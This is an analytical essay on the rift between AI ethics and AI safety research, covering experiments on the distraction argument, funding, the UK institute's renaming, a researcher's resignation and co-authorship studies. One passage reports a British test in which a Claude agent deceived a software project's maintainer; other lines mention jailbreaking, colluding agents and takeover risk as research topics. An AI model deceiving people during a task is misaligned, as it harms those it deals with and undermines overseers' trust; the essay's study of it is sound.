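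A model's reliability is separate from its peak ability. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) shares Gebru's complaint about misplaced trust in AI, applies it to healthcare as well as war, and adds that people unfamiliar with the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes. A model that can prove a new theorem can still give a doctor the wrong answer. The doctor therefore still needs to check its answers, but such errors do not show that the model is harmless.

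### Public attention

Häggström found that nearly all the calls for the other side to keep quiet came from AI ethics. He had begun his essay expecting each field to accuse the other of diverting attention. Safety researchers rarely complained to him about ethicists' work, though they resented being told to stop talking about extinction.

Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of misquoting Hinton. Hinton had said that being replaced by a smarter digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that both of those were happening now and needed urgent attention. Gebru and Torres left out the second half, a cut Häggström calls malicious. Whatever the motive, the cut made Hinton sound much closer to indifferent about bias and discrimination, which he had ranked as the lesser of two serious problems.

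The distraction argument would be sound if the amount of attention were fixed, so that one field could gain only what the other lost. Häggström points out that alarm about AI could also increase total attention and leave both fields better off. Which happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for public opinion, funding and government policy.

Public opinion is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. Two included only Americans, and the third had equal numbers of Americans and Britons. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines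 in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed, with significance corrected for multiple tests.

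| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1–5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| They are likely (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| They would matter (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The borderline fall is the only result that suggests distraction, and it disappeared in a larger experiment. People in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But reading five headlines may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while editors have to choose which ones to put on the front page.

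A smaller 2023 experiment by D. Friedrich, which Häggström cites, supports the same conclusion. Friedrich asked 82 people about AI safety and AI bias, varying the order. Those who answered the safety questions first expressed more support for policies against bias, and were no less concerned about bias or less willing to fund research on it. The reverse order had no significant effect. With so few people, the apparent increase in support could easily be due to chance.

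### Money

Surveys of public concern don't show how funders allocate their money. A foundation can fund safety research while the public worries mostly about jobs, and money it gives to one project is not available for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open its effects on funding and regulation.

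The few available funding figures don't allow a proper comparison. The safety grants of 2015 came to about $7 million, most of it from Musk. A British government competition for ways to reduce bias in AI, launched in 2023, paid out just over £465,000, according to *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) from DSIT, the country's technology department. The two programmes were years apart, and neither represents a field's total funding.

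Even complete totals would not prove that safety had taken money from ethics, because they would not show what the donors would have done otherwise. Musk gave because he feared that AI might kill everyone, and there is little reason to think he would have funded studies of biased policing instead. Gebru's claim that safety money draws away talented students is more plausible, because a student can't spend the same four years on both subjects.

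There is some evidence that AI ethics can gain along with AI safety. Erich Grunewald analyzed what happened to AI ethics after the pause letter and a second public warning in spring 2023. According to Häggström, attention and resources for ethics clearly increased over the rest of that year. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just gotten the general public talking about AI, which could have helped ethics even without the warnings.

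### Official priorities

The British government provides the critics with a better example. When it launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it gave the institute the task of examining "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to extreme but unlikely ones, as Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute* reported. An early progress report from the institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its research on societal impacts.

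On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would now concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, denied that this was a change of direction, telling Parliament that the name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*). His claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's launch remit, at least as a description of what the government had promised.

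In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including the £465,000 competition. The competition had begun before the institute existed, so it hardly replaced the work the institute was giving up. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches technology and society, said he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, The Independent).

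The government did narrow the agency's work at the expense of a present harm, but it presented the change mainly as part of its plans for security and economic growth, not as a response to fear of a distant superintelligence. Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms too. Kyle's letter did cite the *International AI Safety Report* in mentioning that AI models might become a source of danger. Critics cited the same report's finding that AI already causes discrimination, in a statement carried by UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. AI Now (2025) objected mainly to the institute's closer ties with defence, warning that the most advanced models have security weaknesses.

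The decision shows that official attention can be scarce, but national security did more than existential risk to displace work on bias. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not have detected this, because a minister can drop a subject that voters still care about. Their concern makes no difference unless they can punish him for dropping it.

### Where the two aims conflict

Some policies would serve one aim at the expense of the other. Gebru and her co-authors want companies to disclose their training data and model designs, while Christiano wants to keep the methods behind the most powerful systems from spreading. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a rival state stole that work, he argued, companies that discovered a danger could no longer slow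 down without being overtaken.

A law requiring companies to publish the full design of their most advanced models would help outsiders hold the companies to account, but it would also help anyone trying to copy the models. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would reduce the conflict, and publishing a summary of the training data doesn't have to reveal how an algorithm works. Some of the conflict would remain, because secrecy leaves more power with the few companies that already have it. People who put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% a year will accept much more secrecy than those who think the risk is imaginary.

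### Alex Turner's resignation

Safety researchers and ethics critics can want the same thing on surveillance and weapons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned after the company signed a contract with the Pentagon. Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reports that Turner thought the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, and that about 600 Google employees had opposed it.

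In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, Turner described months of trying to prevent the deal. His account begins with Google's part in the supply chain for American immigration enforcement, which is close to the border surveillance that Gebru and her co-authors had raised in 2023. In his own time he drafted limits and oversight rules for government AI contracts, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. He took his case to Jeff Dean, the executive who had explained Gebru's departure to Google's staff in 2020. Turner says Google never evaluated his proposal.

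Leading researchers outside the company disappointed him too. He had hoped to mobilise them at a conference on safe and ethical AI, where he spoke to Yoshua Bengio among others. He headed one part of his account "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI". He also expected some readers to ask whether any of this affected existential risk, and included the question in an appendix. His resignation shows that a person can work on the control of advanced AI and still give up a job over how a government might use it now, though one case can't show how most safety researchers think.

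## The case against dividing the field by near and long term

Someone like Turner is hard to place in either a near-term or a long-term camp. A third group of writers thinks the two categories themselves are at fault. Their main papers appeared between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT made the dispute widely known.

### Purposes and connections

Baum named the two factions "presentists" and "futurists" in a 2018 paper, and in the same paper proposed that people regroup according to why they want to develop AI. "Societalists" want to develop it for its effects on society, while "intellectualists" want to develop it for its own sake, as an intellectual achievement. Baum thought science encouraged the intellectualist attitude. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals by intellectual merit and broader impacts, and scientists often give the impacts less weight.

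To show what would change, he rewrote Crawford's passage calling fear of superintelligence a distraction. In his version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism" about AI. He listed discrimination, unsafe medical products, military uses and a possible threat to human existence together as problems that the triumphalists ignore.

Baum advised starting with near-term issues, because researchers and governments already cared more about them, and using that work to build a habit of caring about society that would last until more advanced AI arrived. He also hoped that some researchers who began thinking about ethics would come to care about future generations. A critic from the AI ethics side could fairly object that this makes work on discrimination partly a way to recruit people to long-term causes.

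Baum's regrouping is also out of date. Now that the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe too, almost everyone in the dispute is nominally a societalist. Baum's categories therefore put Gebru in the same group as the executives she criticises, even though they disagree about who should decide what benefits society.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) kept the two sets of issues but argued that they were connected. They said people who worry about the distant future have reason to follow today's disputes, because research directions, policies and partnerships formed now could significantly affect what happens later. People working on privacy or bias could in turn use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. Turner's fight over government contracts fits the first point well. A government that gets used to buying AI without limits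 on surveillance will probably expect the same terms when the systems are more powerful.

### What "near" and "long" run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, asked what "near-term" and "long-term" mean, and found that writers could switch criteria within a single definition. A 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage described near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by the state of the technology, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is "much more advanced than it is today".

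Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four questions that the words run together:

- **Capabilities:** does the research concern today's AI or much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does the researcher care about effects of every size, or mainly about very large ones?

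All four are matters of degree. The first two are different meanings of "near-term", while the last two are closer to motives for choosing a topic. Separating capabilities from impacts gives this grid, with one example in each cell. The privacy example comes from Prunkl and Whittlestone.

| | Effects felt soon | Effects felt over the long run |
|---|---|---|
| **Today's AI** | A court's software wrongly rates a defendant as likely to reoffend | Constant data collection changes what people expect to keep private |
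| **Much more advanced AI** | A system that can do most office work puts millions out of a job | People permanently lose control of their future to AI |

The usual labels cover only the top left and bottom right of the grid. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting the top right, where a system that already exists does lasting damage. They asked, for example, whether injustice from current algorithms could make inequality irreversible. They placed most of their own research there and AI Now's in the top left. They also wanted more work on the middle of both scales, such as what a sector of the economy might look like in five or ten years.

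In the grid, "impacts" still combines when an effect begins with how long it lasts. An AI takeover within three years, which Christiano fears, would begin soon and might never end. This weakness was easier to miss in 2020, when most experts expected systems capable of a takeover to be decades away, so the longest-lasting effects were usually also expected to begin late.

### The beliefs that divide researchers

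Certainty and extremity conflict as reasons to prioritize a harm, because the harms people understand best have mostly already happened, while the worst have not. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that this conflict may be a central cause of the divide. Ng appealed to certainty when he joked about overpopulation on Mars, since he doubted that anyone could work productively on such a remote problem. Open Philanthropy appealed to extremity when it said that, other things being equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect "more people and more deeply".

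These motives depend on moral and factual beliefs. Some people think they owe more to the living than to future generations, or that the worst-off should come first. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off will probably work on social justice whatever they think about speculative risks. People also disagree about how fast AI will improve, how much damage it might do and whether anyone can usefully prepare.

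Prunkl and Whittlestone used Etzioni's dispute with Bostrom to show how the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mislead. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Etzioni and Bostrom differed more on how important and feasible it was to work on the risk already, which a debate about dates did not address. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked researchers to say which sense of "near-term" they mean and to state the assumptions behind their priorities.

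This is good advice for that exchange, but it would not have settled the argument over the pause letter. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors objected partly to who held power over AI and whose suffering counted. Trust in AI companies isn't one of the four questions, so two people could answer all four the same way and still disagree about whether to let those companies write the rules.

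### A present failure of control

The British test in which a Claude agent deceived a software project's maintainer counts as near-term on all four questions. The system already existed, its effects were immediate, the institute that ran the test documented them, and they were small. Yet Christiano used the incident to explain why he feared an AI takeover.

An ethics researcher looking at the same incident would ask whether the maintainer had agreed to take part in a test. They would also ask who is responsible for the agent's lies, the company that trained it or the institute that set the task. Both fields could study the same records, and keeping test agents away from strangers' projects would address some of each field's concerns.

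A safety researcher and a critic could still disagree about what the incident means. The researcher may see a small sample of what a stronger system would do, while the critic may see a badly run test, much as Gebru blamed OpenAI's security for the hacking incident involving Hugging Face. That disagreement is about how far to extrapolate, so it belongs under certainty. Calling the incident near-term or long-term would not help resolve it.

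### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

People can support the same policy for different reasons. Constitutional lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a famous example, because its supporters could accept the same list of rights without agreeing on why people have them.

Working together on AI policy without resolving the underlying argument makes sense when a decision is urgent and the argument is unlikely to end soon. For example, the pause letter and *Stochastic Parrots* both supported watermarks on synthetic media. Supporters of each could have campaigned together for a watermarking law without settling whether language models understand anything or whether longtermism is dangerous.

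Such an agreement can break when circumstances change, because the parties never worked out its limits. It can also be too vague to matter. Ethics critics and safety researchers could both sign a call for "transparency" and then disagree about whether companies must publish the designs of their most powerful models. An agreement works best when it concerns a specific rule, because each side can see what it is accepting.

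### Who writes with whom

Shared problems might lead members of the two fields to work together. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 terms typical of one field or the other, and had a language model discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, they classed those with only safety terms as pure safety and those with only ethics terms as pure ethics, while about a tenth had both. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

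Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of the links join people in the same field. They also classed 51% of these authors as mixed and did not explain how they counted mixed authors' links, so the figure may overstate how separate the two groups are.

Roytburg and Miller's other figures suggest that they probably assigned each mixed author to the field that author leaned towards. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. For every link between the fields, there are therefore about 2.77 links within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318), so 83.1% of all links (4.92 in every 5.92) stay within a field. The figures fit together like this if the calculation used only two labels, safety and ethics. But the links between the fields can't all come from pure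 authors, because a paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to contain only safety terms and also only ethics terms, which is impossible.

On this reading, the 83.1% means that people mostly write with others who lean the same way, although about half of them have used the vocabulary of both fields. Random pairing would keep about half of the links within a field, but some of the excess over that comes from the method. The same papers determine both who is linked and which way each person leans, so two people who wrote all their papers together would always get the same label.

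The finding about bridges also needs correcting. In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the figure in their results table is for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, so it is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

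A third measure shows a modest gap between the fields. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. The share is slightly lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, so ethics researchers are about as far from each other as they are from safety researchers. With chains of up to seven links, the gap between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

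### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the subjects of about 3,550 papers. Half came from the two main ethics conferences and half from searches for safety research, which included the publications of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They found that researchers in the two fields study several of the same problems, though often with different aims.

| Shared topic | Emphasis in AI ethics | Emphasis in AI safety |
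|---|---|---|
| Explaining AI decisions | Holding someone accountable after a failure | Preventing the failure |
| Testing | Fair outcomes for different groups | Poor performance, misuse and loss of control |
| Governance | Legal liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
| Training data | Where it came from and who owns it | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |

Both fields also study jailbreaking (getting round a model's restrictions) and ways to teach AI systems human values.

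Other topics belong almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers study how people can challenge an automated decision, how algorithms manage workers, and who suffers the environmental damage AI causes. Safety researchers study AI systems that improve themselves, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers also often involve the people affected by AI in their studies, which safety researchers almost never do.

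Safety papers have become more similar to ethics papers over time, but ethics papers have not moved towards safety in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by comparing each year's safety papers with the average ethics paper, using software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent convergence by making all scientific prose more alike. In a later version of the study, with 3,555 papers, they moved the result to an appendix.

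In the later version, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engages with the other field, and they put 95.4% of the papers under "disengagement". Only 59 papers made a serious attempt to bring the fields together, and 32 mainly attacked the other side. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions, but the scoring can't detect a refusal, because a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest score even when its topic overlaps. Someone writing about the circuits inside a neural network may have had no reason to mention AI ethics. The small number of attacks is more informative, since it suggests that most of the hostility is outside research papers.

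Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge other limits. They assumed from the start that there were two fields, and left out "sociotechnical safety", which brings social science into safety research and is an obvious place to look for work connecting the two. They did not study funding, or the online forums where safety researchers hold many of their debates. Their method also classifies every paper from the ethics conferences as ethics, including *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, even though Prunkl wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was known for its long-term focus.

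### Objections to bridging

Shared topics can conceal a conflict over who has power. Roytburg and Miller write that a "truly safe system must be just", and propose testing models for fairness and resistance to jailbreaking at the same time. But a surveillance system can be accurate, treat every group alike and do what its owner wants. A border agency may then consider it both safe and fair, while a migrant who objects to being watched has gained nothing. Testing the model can't settle that dispute, because it is about whether the agency should have the system at all.

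Roytburg and Miller also describe a complaint from engineers that ethicists' calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model. Engineers do need a specification, but a joint project that keeps only the measurable parts of justice will tend to leave out questions about ownership and consent, which matter most to many of the ethics critics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept much of this. They argue for joint work on particular problems and leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should come together, since separate communities can pursue different ideas. They also concede that confrontation may be more useful where a compromise would help a company look ethical or safe without changing what it does. Even someone who rejects Gebru's account of TESCREAL could use this argument to defend her refusal to treat the companies' voluntary standards as progress.

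Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly, as all work on reducing harm from AI. They argue that this is the best definition to adopt because it lets people judge work on its merits instead of drawing an arbitrary line between social and catastrophic harms. They also think a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and whom politicians listen to. On their definition, a specialist in bias or surveillance should have a place in any political discussion of AI safety.

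An ethics researcher might still see this definition as absorbing ethics into safety. It names the whole subject after one of the two communities, so people who use another name and come from other traditions would have to argue for their work as a branch of safety. It also includes research based on whether it aims to reduce harm, which does not fully capture Gebru's wish for many small organisations to build their own models. She wants this partly to spread power more widely.

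Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that they want ethics researchers to have more influence, and that a narrow definition of AI safety makes it easier to leave them out. But a broad definition does not guarantee these researchers influence. The British government gave its institute a broad remit at first, then dropped bias as one of the subjects it covered.
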